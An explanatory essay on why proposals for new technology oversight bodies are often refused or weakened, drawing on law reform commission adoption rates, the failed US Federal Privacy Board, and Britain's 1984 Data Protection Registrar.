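# Why recommendations for new technology oversight bodies are so often not adopted

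## What counts as adoption, and how often governments adopt recommendations

A technology oversight body is a public body with a standing duty to monitor, license, investigate or enforce rules on a technology. Examples include Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, and the privacy regulators that now exist in most democracies. An advisory body gives advice but cannot compel anyone to follow it. Many oversight bodies begin when a commission, committee or expert panel (the recommending body) studies a technology, concludes that existing arrangements will be inadequate, and recommends that the government set up a new institution.

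Since the 1970s, recommending bodies have proposed new oversight bodies for computer databases, embryo research, genetic testing, online harms and artificial intelligence. Governments created some of these bodies, and weakened others or gave their work to an existing regulator. They refused some proposals, and accepted others but later undid them. As of December 2026, governments have proposals before them for overseeing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a few companies make. The earlier proposals are useful evidence about how these may fare, but they need careful interpretation, because "adopted" can mean several things and because governments adopt recommendations in general more often than one might expect.

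### Who proposes oversight bodies

Law reform commissions are standing public bodies, independent of ministers, that review areas of law and propose changes. England and Wales has had one since 1965, and Australia has had a federal one since 1975. Ministers have some influence over both commissions but cannot dictate their findings. The Lord Chancellor, who is also the British justice secretary, appoints the chair and the four commissioners of the Law Commission of England and Wales. According to the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), its projects come partly from its own programme of work and partly from ministers' requests. In Australia, the Attorney-General refers each inquiry.

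In *Bridging distances in approach*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2013) contrasted Australia, which has often left questions about new technology to law reform commissions, with Europe, where technology assessment matters more. In technology assessment, an office, usually attached to a parliament, studies a technology's likely effects and informs legislators and the public. The United States founded the first such office in 1972, and a Republican Congress later defunded it.

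The other recommending bodies are temporary or political. The Crown appoints a royal commission, on ministers' advice, to inquire into a single subject. A minister appoints a committee of inquiry, which does similar work less formally. Both disband once they have reported, so their members have no continuing job of following up on the report. Parliamentary committees consist of serving legislators, who generally choose their own subjects. A minister or department picks the specialists on an expert panel, often for a few months' work.

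### From report to working body

The Commonwealth's *Publication, Implementation and Following Up a Report*, a chapter in a handbook for law reformers written around 2017, describes a path after publication that is much the same across Commonwealth countries. The report goes to the responsible ministry. If the cabinet approves the recommendations, legislative drafters turn them into a bill, unless the report already contains one. The legislature then debates the bill in committee and in full session. The proposal can wait at any of these points. The chapter warns that possibly nobody in government will read the whole report thoroughly before the government settles its response.

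Some countries set deadlines for governments to respond to law reform reports. In England and Wales, an agreement between the Law Commission and the government calls for an interim response within six months and a final one within a year. Since 2009, a New Zealand minister who rejects a Law Commission report has had 120 working days to tell parliament. In Australia, the Attorney-General must table a report within 15 sitting days of receiving it, but according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026), the government has no set time in which to respond. Deadlines have not always produced responses. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Implementation of our work* lists a 2016 report on family violence and homicide to which the government has made no formal response.

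After Parliament passes an act, ministers still have to bring it into force, appoint people and find money. Self-driving cars show how long the whole process can take even when little goes wrong. The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart reported in January 2022, the government agreed to most of their recommendations that August, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026), the government intends to finish putting the act into effect in the second half of 2027. That is more than five years after the commissions reported, although ministers were in favour throughout.

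### Five outcomes

A proposal for a new body can end in five ways.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Created as proposed | The legislature sets up a new body with the main powers and the independence that the recommending body asked for | A British committee of inquiry asked in 1984 for a licensing authority for embryo research and fertility treatment; Parliament legislated for one in 1990 |
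| Created in weaker form | A new body exists, but it lacks a main power, its independence or much of its intended scope | A British committee asked in 1978 for a Data Protection Authority; Parliament provided in 1984 for a single registrar with narrower powers |
| Given to an existing body | The government assigns the work to an institution it already has | The Law Commission asked in 2023 for an expert group on digital assets; the Ministry of Justice gave that (purely advisory) work to an existing taskforce |
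| Refused | The government says no, or does nothing for about ten years | The New Zealand Law Commission proposed a news media standards authority in 2013; the government did not set it up |
| Created and later closed | The body comes into being and a later government or legislature ends it | Canada legislated for a fertility regulator in 2004, after a royal commission had proposed one, and announced its closure in 2012 |

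The fifth outcome can only follow one of the first two, so a single label per case would lose information. Each case below therefore lists the first outcome within about ten years of the report and the state of the body today. If a government was asked for an oversight body and set up an advisory one, that counts as creation in weaker form.

The ten-year limit follows the commissions' own practice. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Implementation*, a table of the outcomes of its reports, uses the label "awaiting response" only for reports completed within the past ten years. The New Zealand commission also monitors implementation for ten years. The Australian commission reported on freedom of information in January 1996, and its table attributes the Australian Information Commissioner Act of 2010 to that report. Under the ten-year limit, a commissioner established fourteen years after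 the report counts first as refused and then as existing today. That seems fair, since nobody was doing the job for most of that time.

### How often governments adopt recommendations of any kind

Taken at face value, the published implementation rates for law reform commissions are high. The Commonwealth handbook gives an average of 68.3% across 12 law reform agencies, calculated from annual reports the agencies had posted online. The Law Commission's undated *Implementation Table* gives a rate of more than two-thirds for the Commission's own recommendations.

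The Law Commission's latest count is slightly lower. Between its foundation in 1965 and 31 March 2026 it published 262 law reform reports, and it lists 171 of them (65%) as implemented in whole or in part. The government has accepted another 25 (10%) at least in part but has not yet acted on them, and has accepted 6 (2%) but will not implement them. It has rejected 31 (12%) and has yet to respond to 19 (7%). The commission classes the remaining 10 as superseded.

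The Lord Chancellor's own report to Parliament, which the Ministry of Justice published in February 2026, lists projects by status but gives no percentage. Counting its entries gives 2 projects implemented during the year, 18 in progress and 20 awaiting a government decision. The oldest report awaiting a decision, on ending tenancies when tenants default, dates from 2006. The entry for decisions not to implement is "Nil".

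Australia's commission reported an even higher implementation rate, 86% in 2015–16 against its own target of 85%. Implementation is no longer among its performance measures, which now include punctuality, citations and the number of submissions it receives.

### Why these rates are a poor guide to new bodies

Proposals for new regulators probably succeed less often than the rate of about two in three in these figures, for several reasons.

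The first is partial adoption. Commissions count whole reports, and a new body may be only one of dozens of recommendations in a report. The Law Commission's 171 include reports that the government has implemented only in part and some where the work is still under way. The Australian commission calls a report substantially implemented once most of its key recommendations have taken effect. It gives that label to its 2003 report on genetic information, although the government set up an advisory committee instead of the independent commission it had asked for.

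New Zealand's list shows the same thing more sharply. The New Zealand Law Commission states that most of its reports are implemented in whole or substantial part, yet three of its entries concern a proposed standing body and none of the three has come into existence:

- Parliament passed an act on harmful digital communications in 2015, largely following a briefing from the commission's review of news media, but the government did not set up the media standards authority that the final report proposed.
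- Parliament changed the law on sexual violence trials in 2021, again largely as recommended in a 2015 report, while the commission's proposal for a sexual violence commission has had no response.
- The government accepted a 2020 recommendation for an independent body to oversee the use of DNA in criminal investigations, and then undertook to consider when the work could go ahead.

In the first two cases, the government adopted the legal changes but did not create the institution. Three cases are too few to calculate an adoption rate, and the sexual violence commission did not concern technology, but they show how a commission can have a high adoption rate overall and a low one for new bodies.

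Delay also makes adoption rates harder to interpret. In the Australian table, a 2009 act counts as adoption of a 1993 report on security over personal property, and the Law Enforcement Integrity Commissioner Act of 2006 counts as adoption of a December 1996 report. A rate that covers a commission's whole history treats these reports the same as ones adopted promptly. Governments can also respond differently to the same report. In 2008 the British government rejected, for England, a Law Commission report on rented homes, but the Welsh government accepted it and Wales passed an act implementing it in 2016.

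Official lists also understate refusals. The February 2026 report lists "Nil" under decisions not to implement, but it files surrogacy under "awaiting a Government decision" even though it states that the government does not currently intend to put forward the Law Commission's legislation. For a proposed body, such a decision has the same practical effect as a refusal while it lasts.

The largest distortion in adoption rates probably comes from the choice of subjects. A review of law reform bodies by the University of Queensland's Pro Bono Centre (2025) found that commissions tend to pick safe, doctrinal topics and avoid politically sensitive ones. Britain has a special parliamentary procedure for "uncontroversial" Law Commission bills, which generally means bills that the front benches of all parties in the House of Lords support in principle. Twelve bills have taken this route, on matters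 such as trusts, insurance contracts, arbitration and electronic trade documents, and none set up a new regulator. A regulator needs money every year and companies must answer to it, so a bill to create one will seldom be uncontroversial in this sense.

No published dataset appears to measure how often governments adopt proposals for new oversight bodies specifically. The commissions' figures cover every kind of recommendation, and they exclude royal commissions, parliamentary committees and expert panels, which made many of the best-known proposals for technology regulators. The claim that governments often fail to adopt such proposals therefore rests on documented cases, which are not a random sample. Failures may be overrepresented because historians and campaigners write about the striking ones, or underrepresented because a proposal that a ministry quietly dropped may leave hardly any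 trace. It is hard to know which effect is larger. The cases can show how proposals succeed or fail, but they cannot be used to estimate how often governments adopt them.

### Why some commissions avoid proposing new bodies

Any such percentage would also miss the bodies that nobody formally proposed, and commissions can be reluctant to propose new ones. In *A Human Genetics Commission of Australia*, part of its 2003 report on genetic information, the Australian Law Reform Commission stated a "strong preference to utilise or build upon existing institutions wherever possible". It said it would hesitate to recommend a new body if existing agencies could do the work as efficiently and effectively.

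It then set out when a new federal body might nonetheless be justified:

- There is no plausible institutional alternative, even if the government rearranged functions or gave an existing body more money and staff.
- The new body would be an efficient and effective use of public funds.
- The federal government has, or wants, a stake in the area and can contribute by leading or coordinating at national level.

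The commission added that the federal government must also have the constitutional power to act.

The commission did not apply the first condition strictly. It judged that human genetics met the condition even though a committee of the medical research council was available as an alternative, and it gave weight to public confidence in a body visibly independent of that council. A strict reading would rule out almost any new institution, because an existing agency with enough money and staff could plausibly take on nearly anything.

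The Australian commission's policy goes back to its 2000 report on the federal civil justice system, which discussed "federal agency non-proliferation". The commission had suggested a Federal Legal Services Forum in an earlier discussion paper but decided in the final report not to recommend one. Because that proposal never reached ministers as a recommendation, no count of refusals includes it. The commission's proposals that do reach governments have already passed a test much like the one a finance ministry would apply, so a refusal is harder to attribute to a careless recommendation.

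Proposals that rely on an existing regulator can also go unadopted. In its 2023 report on surrogacy, the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed that non-profit organisations oversee surrogacy agreements under the supervision of the fertility regulator, which had existed for three decades. The British government has set the proposal aside for now, citing limited time for new legislation.

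## The Federal Privacy Board in the United States, proposed in 1974 and again in 1977

Congress first considered a national privacy regulator in 1974, and members have proposed versions of one ever since, but none has become law. The case is unusually well documented because the White House's internal objections are now public and an official commission later studied how federal agencies behaved without a regulator.

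### Ervin's bill

In the early 1970s federal agencies were moving their files on citizens to computers, and Congress had learned that the Army was using computers to track civilians' political activities. In July 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed a code of fair information practice. The code banned secret systems of records on people and let individuals see and correct their own records. The committee wanted penalties and private lawsuits to enforce the code.

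Senator Sam Ervin, the North Carolina Democrat who chaired the Senate's Watergate inquiry, proposed a Federal Privacy Board with power to investigate violations and issue cease-and-desist orders. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), his bill as introduced covered every public and private organisation that kept a personal information system. The House of Representatives was working on a narrower measure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Privacy Act*, House members mainly wanted a procedure for people to find, review and correct federal files about themselves.

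At hearings in June 1974, businesses objected to the bill's coverage. They said that they could not afford to comply without passing the cost on to consumers, and that Congress had little evidence about private record-keeping. Alan Westin, who had directed a National Academy of Sciences study of data banks and wanted legislation, also thought it impractical and dangerous to register and regulate tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind. Most business witnesses did not object to a study of the private sector.

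By September the Senate committee, which Ervin chaired, had agreed to narrow the bill's coverage and weaken the proposed board's powers. Its revised bill applied mainly to federal agencies and replaced the board with a five-member Privacy Protection Commission. The commission could subpoena evidence, inspect federal data banks, hold hearings on violations and examine agencies' plans for new systems, but it could only recommend corrective action. The committee said it lacked the evidence to justify broad regulatory powers and expected considerable cooperation from industry. It also hoped that agencies would take the commission's advice seriously if they knew Congress might later give the commission more power.

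President Gerald Ford's administration opposed even this version. In August, one of its privacy aides, Carole Parsons (1974), had warned a colleague that the new Senate draft had "serious problems from our perspective", though she did not list them. In a White House statement issued on 9 October, Ford said he did not favour "a separate Commission or Board bureaucracy" with power to define privacy.

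Congress decided the commission's form in its final week. According to the Department of Justice's *Legislative History*, the two chambers held no conference committee, and committee staff wrote the final text. They reduced the commission to a two-year study body with seven members. In the White House's *S. 3418* (1974), the file that went to Ford with the bill, the budget office said it "would have preferred a bill which had no Privacy Commission in it", but considered a study role a substantial improvement on earlier versions. No department recommended a veto. An aide told Ford that most had muted their comments because they expected him to sign "for political reasons". He signed the Privacy Act on 31 December 1974.

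The act set rules for federal agencies and left supervision to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. The Senate committee had considered and rejected that arrangement in September because a unit within the president's staff would have no guarantee of independence. The act thus gave the board's proposed role to an existing body, but with much weaker powers than Ervin had wanted.

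### What the study commission recommended

The Privacy Protection Study Commission began work in June 1975 under David Linowes, an academic and corporate executive. Two of its seven members were serving congressmen. Its executive director was Carole Parsons, who had been uneasy about the Senate's draft. Congress initially authorised $1.5 million for the commission, and in *S. 3435*, a memorandum to Ford, Cannon (1976) recommended approving an increase to $2 million.

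The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* went to President Jimmy Carter in July 1977 with 162 recommendations. The commissioners decided against extending the Privacy Act to business because they feared that uniform federal requirements for every private record keeper would give the government an unprecedented role in monitoring flows of information through society. They proposed separate rules for areas such as credit, banking, insurance and medical records, and relied mainly on individuals to enforce them in court. A person would be able to sue for access to a file without showing financial loss. If a bank or insurer deliberately breached a customer's legitimate expectation of confidentiality, a court could award between $1,000 and $10,000 on top of actual losses. Existing bodies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state insurance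 departments, would deal with repeated or systematic violations.

The commission relied on voluntary action in two main areas. It thought organisations renting or exchanging mailing lists should tell people and let them opt out, and it had reason to believe the industry would agree. It also left most employment records to employers' goodwill, because these varied too much for a uniform law. Elsewhere it usually recommended legislation, since it expected voluntary compliance to be "too uneven to be dependable".

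The commission also asked the president and Congress to establish an independent entity within the federal government, which might be a Federal Privacy Board or some other independent unit. It would have four functions:

- Monitor how the new privacy laws were working, and take part in other agencies' proceedings that would materially affect privacy.
- Research and investigate areas of privacy concern and, if Congress so directed, help citizens question whether an organisation should be collecting certain information at all.
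- Issue interpretative rules that federal agencies must follow in applying the Privacy Act.
- Advise the president, Congress, federal agencies and, on request, the states on the privacy implications of proposed laws and regulations.

The proposed board could enforce only the Privacy Act, and only against federal agencies. If the Federal Reserve revised its rules on consumer credit, the board could testify and comment on the changes but could not block or alter them. Companies would not have to register with the board, report to it or get its approval for new record systems.

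The commission still wanted a permanent body. It argued that record-keeping was changing quickly and would keep raising new problems, that responsibility would otherwise fall to many agencies with more pressing work, and that somebody had to settle conflicting interpretations of the law. It also wanted "some influential 'prodding' structure" to keep up the pressure.

The board proposed in 1977 was stronger in one respect than the Senate committee's version of September 1974, whose guidelines agencies could have ignored. But it would have had no enforcement power over private companies, so the main business objection to Ervin's board hardly applied to it.

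### The opponents' case and the evidence on compliance

Opponents of a privacy body argued that it would cost too much, add another layer of bureaucracy and duplicate what sensible agencies would do anyway. In 1974 the chairman of the White House's privacy committee testified that he could think of no standard for collecting information more precise than asking officials "to exercise their very best judgment". Elliot Richardson, a former health secretary who supported legislation, also expected little trouble, because accurate and fair records were in the agencies' own interest. He still wanted enforcement provisions to overcome officials' initial resistance.

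The Privacy Protection Study Commission tested these expectations by interviewing hundreds of people in the agencies and reviewing the agencies' annual reports. On balance it judged compliance "neither deplorable nor exemplary". Agencies had published notices describing 6,723 systems, which held 3.8 billion records, and having to publish notices had made some agencies reconsider what they kept. But the duty to keep records accurate, complete and relevant had made little difference. Hardly any agency had a formal way of reviewing existing files, and many lower-level staff knew little about the act. One unit had rearranged its personnel records by civil service grade instead of by name, because the act covered only records that an agency retrieved by a name or other personal identifier.

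Outside supervision was weak too. Agencies had to report each new or substantially changed system to the budget office, both houses of Congress and the study commission. None of the recipients had the staff or expertise to evaluate every report. The act depended heavily on private lawsuits, which were expensive and usually required proof of injury and wilful misconduct. The commission concluded that enforcement by individuals was "simply ineffective on a broad scale".

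The opponents' cost estimates proved too high. In 1974 the budget office had predicted that the act would cost $200 million to $300 million a year, plus $100 million to start. By 1977 it put the start-up cost at about $29 million and the first year's operations at about $37 million. The low cost is weak evidence for a regulator, because it may partly reflect how little agencies did. Congress had appropriated no extra money for the act, and the commission found that agencies had few incentives to do more than the minimum. The figures also don't directly show what a board would have cost, although the study commission had run its own large inquiry on an authorisation of $2 million.

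Some of the findings supported those who trusted agencies to police themselves. Agencies with formal procedures, training and internal audits complied best. The commission therefore wanted one official in charge at each agency, and thought that person could hold staff to account in a way no outsider could. It also saw a need for an independent body where agencies had a conflict of interest or had to agree on common rules. In particular, nobody was in a position to decide whether a given record system should exist at all. This argument was narrower than Ervin's, but the opponents had no good answer to it, because an agency that wants a database is poorly placed to judge whether it should have one. The findings covered only the act's first two years. They also concerned only federal agencies, so they are little help in judging whether businesses would have regulated themselves.

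### What Congress did with the report

Harold Relyea's *Privacy Protection* (2005), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the initial response in Congress as largely positive. Members introduced about 200 bills incorporating the commission's recommendations. The most ambitious attempt would have applied fair information practices to insurance and medical records, but it failed in the last days of the Congress that ended in 1980. The opposition was strong enough to discourage further attempts for several years.

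Relyea wrote that the commission's recommendations did not become law, which is broadly right, with one exception. In 1978 Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which, much as the commission had recommended, generally gave bank customers notice and a chance to object before a federal agency obtained their records. As with the New Zealand reports discussed earlier, legislators were more willing to change the rules than to create a new oversight body.

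The budget office continued to supervise federal agencies on privacy. A separate Commission on Federal Paperwork, which was looking for ways to reduce form-filling, proposed a central office to coordinate the government's information management. Congress created that office within the budget office through the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980. The act also told the budget director to develop privacy policies, advise agencies and monitor their compliance with the Privacy Act. This was part of what the privacy commission had wanted, but the officials in charge were not independent and had many other concerns. Because Congress followed the paperwork commission's advice rather than the privacy commission's, the 1977 proposal is best counted as refused. The United States has no such body today.

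The commission's idea of a responsible official in each agency did better, but Congress took 27 years to act on it. A large spending act for 2005 required agencies to have a chief privacy officer. The provision appeared to cover only agencies funded by one part of the act, and it seemed to assign duties to existing staff without creating new posts. Within months, the chairman of the House Government Reform Committee introduced a bill to repeal it.

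### A board without regulatory powers

Robert Gellman, a privacy consultant who had worked for many years on the staff of the House subcommittee responsible for the Privacy Act, revived the case for a board in a 2003 article in the *Hastings Law Journal*. He proposed a permanent, independent board with no regulatory powers that would advise, investigate, report and help businesses develop their own standards. Gellman thought such a body could do useful work and would attract less opposition than a regulator. The history gives this argument only limited support, because Congress had refused the 1977 entity even though it would have had no power over private companies.

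Congress did create a privacy board in 2004, for a different purpose. That July, the 9/11 Commission recommended a board within the executive branch to oversee the government's commitment to civil liberties as its security powers grew. In December, Congress included a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The bill was already likely to pass. It carried out many of the commission's other recommendations, and members had strong reasons to support it whatever they thought of the board.

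The new body started out weak. Relyea described a five-member board within the Executive Office of the President whose members served at the president's pleasure and had no subpoena power. By May 2005 President George W. Bush had not appointed any of them. His initial budget papers included no money for the board, and the White House later asked for $750,000. Four senators who complained about the delay compared that sum with the $13 million sought for the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security.

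Congress rebuilt the board in 2007 as an independent agency. All members now needed Senate confirmation and served six-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. The seats were empty from early 2008 until 2012. In January 2014, the board reported that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records lacked a sound legal basis and should end. Congress ended it the following year. The board could not stop the programme itself, so the outcome is a fair example of what Gellman had hoped an advisory and investigative body could achieve.

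In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members. One seat was already vacant, so a single member remained, two short of a quorum. Two of the dismissed members sued, and a federal judge ruled in their favour that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling while the government appealed. The 2007 act had fixed the length of members' terms without saying when a president could remove them. The president could not abolish the board alone, because its existence and powers came from an act of Congress, but the dismissals left it unable to take formal decisions. The board was created broadly as proposed and still exists in law, but without a quorum it could no longer start new investigations or issue reports in its own name.

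### California's agency and the plan for the FTC

Meanwhile, members of Congress had returned to the idea of a full regulator. In 2019 two California Democrats in the House, Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, proposed a Digital Privacy Agency. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York followed in 2020 with a bill for a Data Protection Agency, which she reintroduced in 2021. These agencies could have made rules, investigated companies and sought penalties, so they resembled Ervin's original board more than the 1977 entity. None of the bills got out of committee.

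In November 2020, about 56% of California voters approved Proposition 24, a ballot measure backed mainly by the property developer Alastair Mactaggart. It established the California Privacy Protection Agency without the legislature having to pass a bill. The agency has a five-member board, the power to make rules and fine companies, and at least $10 million a year in state funds. The legislature can amend the measure only in ways consistent with its purpose, so the agency is harder to weaken than one created by an ordinary act.

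No commission or expert panel had recommended the agency, so it does not count as an adopted recommendation. It is still a useful comparison because the ballot measure bypassed the legislature, and similar federal proposals had repeatedly failed in Congress. This route requires a wealthy sponsor and a state that allows ballot initiatives, and it has no federal equivalent. In 2025 the agency fined Honda $632,500 and the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million over their handling of customers' privacy rights.

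The existence of California's privacy agency has also complicated federal legislation. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have given privacy oversight to a new bureau inside the FTC and overridden most state privacy laws. California's agency opposed the bill, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said it did not guarantee the same protections as California's law. The full House never voted on it. A similar proposal in 2024, which also relied on the FTC, collapsed when the committee cancelled its vote.

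Unlike in 1974, negotiators from both parties accepted that a federal body should enforce privacy rules against companies. Giving the work to an existing commission answered the earlier objection to creating a new bureaucracy, but the negotiators failed to agree on which laws the new rules would override and when individuals could sue. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal regulator dedicated to personal data. The FTC pursues companies case by case, mainly under its general power against unfair and deceptive practices, and the Office of Management and Budget still oversees how federal agencies apply the Privacy Act.

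## The Data Protection Authority in Britain, proposed in 1978

British ministers disliked the idea of a privacy regulator for much the same reasons as the Ford White House. They created one anyway, in 1984, because British companies feared losing data processing work to countries with privacy laws. The regulator was much weaker than the one a government committee had proposed in 1978.

### Two committees and a slow response

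Lloyd writes in *Data Processing and Individual Freedom* (1988) that the 1984 act looks strikingly like a bill that the Conservative backbencher Kenneth Baker introduced in 1969. Baker's bill, which would have set up a registrar and a register of computer users, did not become law.

In 1970 the Labour government appointed a Committee on Privacy under Kenneth Younger, a former minister, and limited it to the private sector. The committee twice asked to examine government records as well, but a Labour and then a Conservative Home Secretary refused. In July 1972 it reported that private-sector computers were not yet a threat to privacy. It still proposed ten principles for handling personal information, such as collecting no more than necessary and letting people find out what an organisation held about them. It also proposed a standing, independent advisory body to follow developments in computing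 and suggest further laws.

The government promised a response by the end of 1973, but it came in December 1975, under a different government, as two white papers (official statements of policy). One described the government's own computer systems. In the other, the government went further than the Younger committee, declaring that computer users could "no longer remain the sole judges" of whether their systems protected privacy. Ministers now wanted legal standards and some way to enforce them, and they appointed another committee to work out the details.

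According to The National Archives' *Data Protection Committee*, the Home Secretary appointed this second committee on 22 July 1976, with Sir Norman Lindop, director of Hatfield Polytechnic, as chairman. The Lindop Committee met 50 times, received 307 submissions and reported on 27 July 1978, but a printing dispute delayed publication until December. The Labour Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, then opened a new consultation and declined to set a rigid time limit, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament. Labour lost office five months later.

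Roy Hattersley, who spoke for Labour on home affairs in 1983, complained that both committees had been unlucky with elections. This is only partly fair to the Conservatives, because Labour had Lindop's report for nine months and spent that time preparing and holding a consultation on questions the committee had already put to every interested group.

### What Lindop asked for

The committee recommended a Data Protection Authority with several members, independent of ministers. Organisations that used computers to handle personal data would have to register with it but would not need a licence, because the committee thought licensing too cumbersome.

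The authority would mainly write codes of practice, one for each kind of record-keeping, such as employment, banking or medicine. The Law Reform Committee of South Australia, which recommended a similar scheme for its own state, counted 37 categories in Lindop's provisional list, and Lloyd gives the committee's estimate of the final number as around 50. Each code would pass through Parliament as secondary legislation and have the force of law. A rule that data must be relevant is hard to enforce because people can argue about what is relevant, but a code could specify what a bank or an employer could collect and how long it could keep the data.

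The committee wanted an authority that could call witnesses, demand documents, order an organisation to change its practices, seek an injunction and prosecute, according to McBride's *Citizen's Privacy and Data Banks* (1984). It concentrated on preventing harm because it thought individuals would lack the expertise and money to enforce the rules themselves. The American study commission had found the same about individuals a year earlier.

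The proposal would have placed even the police and the security services under a code and an independent supervisor. This gave the Home Office a conflict of interest in deciding on it, because the department was responsible for policing and national security as well as data protection policy. The Register's *Thatcher's data protection legacy* (2013) treats this conflict as a main reason for the proposal's poor reception. The Home Office had already refused to show the committee its plans for the computer of the Metropolitan Police's Special Branch, the unit that kept files on suspected subversives.

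### The refusal

Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives took office in May 1979, promising to cut public spending and the number of quangos, public bodies that operate outside government departments. Most replies to the consultation had arrived by July, but the following March a minister could not say when the government would decide (Hansard, 1980). Departments were also worried about their own costs. The Department of Employment said in a written answer in July 1980 that it expected compliance with Lindop's scheme to be expensive, but that it could not give a figure until the codes were written (Hansard, 1980).

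On 19 March 1981 the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, announced that the government would legislate, but that it wanted to keep companies' costs down and public sector costs within existing plans. "We do not therefore propose to set up an independent data protection authority," he wrote in Hansard (1981). He took Younger's principles as his starting point, although Younger had not been allowed to study government records.

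The Home Office then planned to run the register itself. In January 1982 the Labour MP Michael Meacher introduced a bill to create Lindop's authority and told the Commons that he found the Home Office plan "wholly unacceptable" (Hansard, 1982). Ministers gave way on who would run the register. On 15 February a junior minister said the government had in mind an independent registrar with a small staff (Hansard, 1982). Two days later Whitelaw again refused to create the authority, and the white paper of April 1982 confirmed the plan for a single Registrar. The government introduced a bill that December, lost it when Thatcher called the 1983 election, and introduced another within weeks of winning. The Data Protection Act became law on 12 July 1984.

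### Why ministers legislated at all

By 1981 Sweden, West Germany, France and several other European countries had data protection laws, and regulators there could stop companies sending personal records to countries without such laws. Lloyd cites British firms that had lost contracts to process Swedish health and financial data. In 1980 an industrialist wrote to *The Times* that other countries were starting to see Britain as a "pirate offshore data haven".

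The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on personal data for signature in January 1981. Countries that joined could not normally block data going to one another on privacy grounds, but they could still block data going to countries outside the convention. A government had to bring its own law up to the convention's standards before ratifying.

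This created an unusual alliance of the computer industry and the National Council for Civil Liberties. The commercial director of Lucas Industries, a large engineering company, warned that Britain's balance of payments would suffer unless the government implemented Lindop's recommendations. In the Lords in January 1983, the former Labour Lord Chancellor Lord Elwyn-Jones said the convention had put "a pistol to the Government's head" (Hansard, 1983). He was an opponent, but Whitelaw gave a similar account in the Commons in April, saying, "We must not allow any excuse for sanctions against the United Kingdom" (Hansard, 1983). Whitelaw also thought some regulation would reassure the public and so help the computer industry to grow.

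There was fairly little evidence of actual losses, and ministers were mostly responding to what they expected other countries to do. In June 1980, Whitelaw was still asking MPs for any information they had about the effect on British firms (Hansard, 1980). The convention did not come into force until October 1985, more than a year after Parliament passed the act.

Trade pressure explains why Britain passed the law better than it explains why the regulator was independent. The convention required suitable sanctions and remedies but not an independent supervisory body, which the Council of Europe added only in a 2001 protocol. Ministers could probably have ratified it with the Home Office in charge, and the Registrar's independence seems to have come from domestic criticism of that plan. The government rejected the rest of Lindop's design, and State Research Bulletin's *Data protection* (1982)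 described the white paper's seven pages of proposals as the minimum needed for ratification. The US Congress had refused to create a Federal Privacy Board, and the US government preferred the looser guidelines that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 1980.

### What the Registrar could do

| | Lindop's proposal, 1978 | Data Protection Act 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An independent authority with several members | One Registrar, whom only a vote of both Houses of Parliament could remove |
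| Rules for each sector | Codes with the force of law, written by the authority | Voluntary codes, written by trade associations |
| Police and security services | Under their own codes and independent supervision | Police must register but have several exemptions; national security exempt |
| Investigation | Inspections, spot checks, witnesses and documents | Entry to premises with a judge's warrant |
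| Compensation | For damage caused by breaking a code | For damage caused by inaccuracy, loss or unauthorised disclosure |

Whitelaw argued that one person would be cheaper than a committee and could act faster and more consistently. He also argued that a Registrar could take advice from anyone, while a committee would represent only some of the interests involved. Hattersley thought that a single government appointee would be unable to stand up to the government, the largest holder of personal records. The Registrar had strong job security, similar to a High Court judge's, but under the 1983 bill the Home Secretary controlled the office's budget and staffing.

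The small staff was probably a bigger handicap than having one person in charge. According to a Conservative briefing of April 1983, in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, the Registrar was expected to have a staff of 20. The Home Office cautiously estimated that the act would cover 80,000 computer systems, or 4,000 for each employee, and McBride thought that estimates of 300,000 or more might be accurate. A board with so few staff would have faced the same problem.

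Registration used up much of this capacity. Whitelaw had told MPs that it would involve answering about half a dozen questions. According to The Register, organisations had to fill in a 16-page form for each purpose for which they held data, and managers mostly saw the act as an administrative chore. The principles applied only to registered organisations. If one broke them, the Registrar could serve an enforcement notice or strike it off the register, which made it a crime to keep using the data. A company that failed to register committed an offence, but the Registrar could not order it to treat people's data properly. McBride also doubted whether the Registrar had enough investigative power to use these sanctions well.

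The loss of binding codes made the biggest difference to enforcement, because the Registrar had to establish case by case what a vague principle meant for a particular industry. In June 1984 Labour asked for the Registrar to at least publish advisory codes, but the Home Office minister David Waddington agreed only to a duty to encourage trade associations to write their own. He argued that no code could anticipate everything, so a company might follow one and still breach the principles, which would put the Registrar in an awkward position (Hansard, 1984). This is a reasonable objection to letting companies use a code as a complete defence, but it does not explain why breaking a code could not count against them.

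Case-by-case enforcement could work, though slowly. Credit reference agencies used to mark people down because of the debts of strangers who had previously lived at the same address. The Registrar ordered them to stop, the agencies appealed, and in 1991 the Data Protection Tribunal largely upheld the orders. A code for credit agencies could have settled the question for the whole industry in advance, although industry lobbying might have weakened it before it reached Parliament.

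### From Registrar to Information Commission

In 1995 the European Union adopted a directive that required every member state to have an independent data protection authority with powers to investigate and intervene. Britain's 1998 act kept the Registrar's office but, according to the text on Legislationline, renamed its holder the Data Protection Commissioner. The title became Information Commissioner in 2001, when the office took on freedom of information. The office had about 200 staff by 2003.

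Parliament legislated for fines in 2008, a few months after the tax authority lost two disks containing the child benefit records of 25 million people. The regulator could impose fines of up to £500,000 from 2010, and the maximum is now £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These changes did not require a board, since one person held all the office's legal powers throughout.

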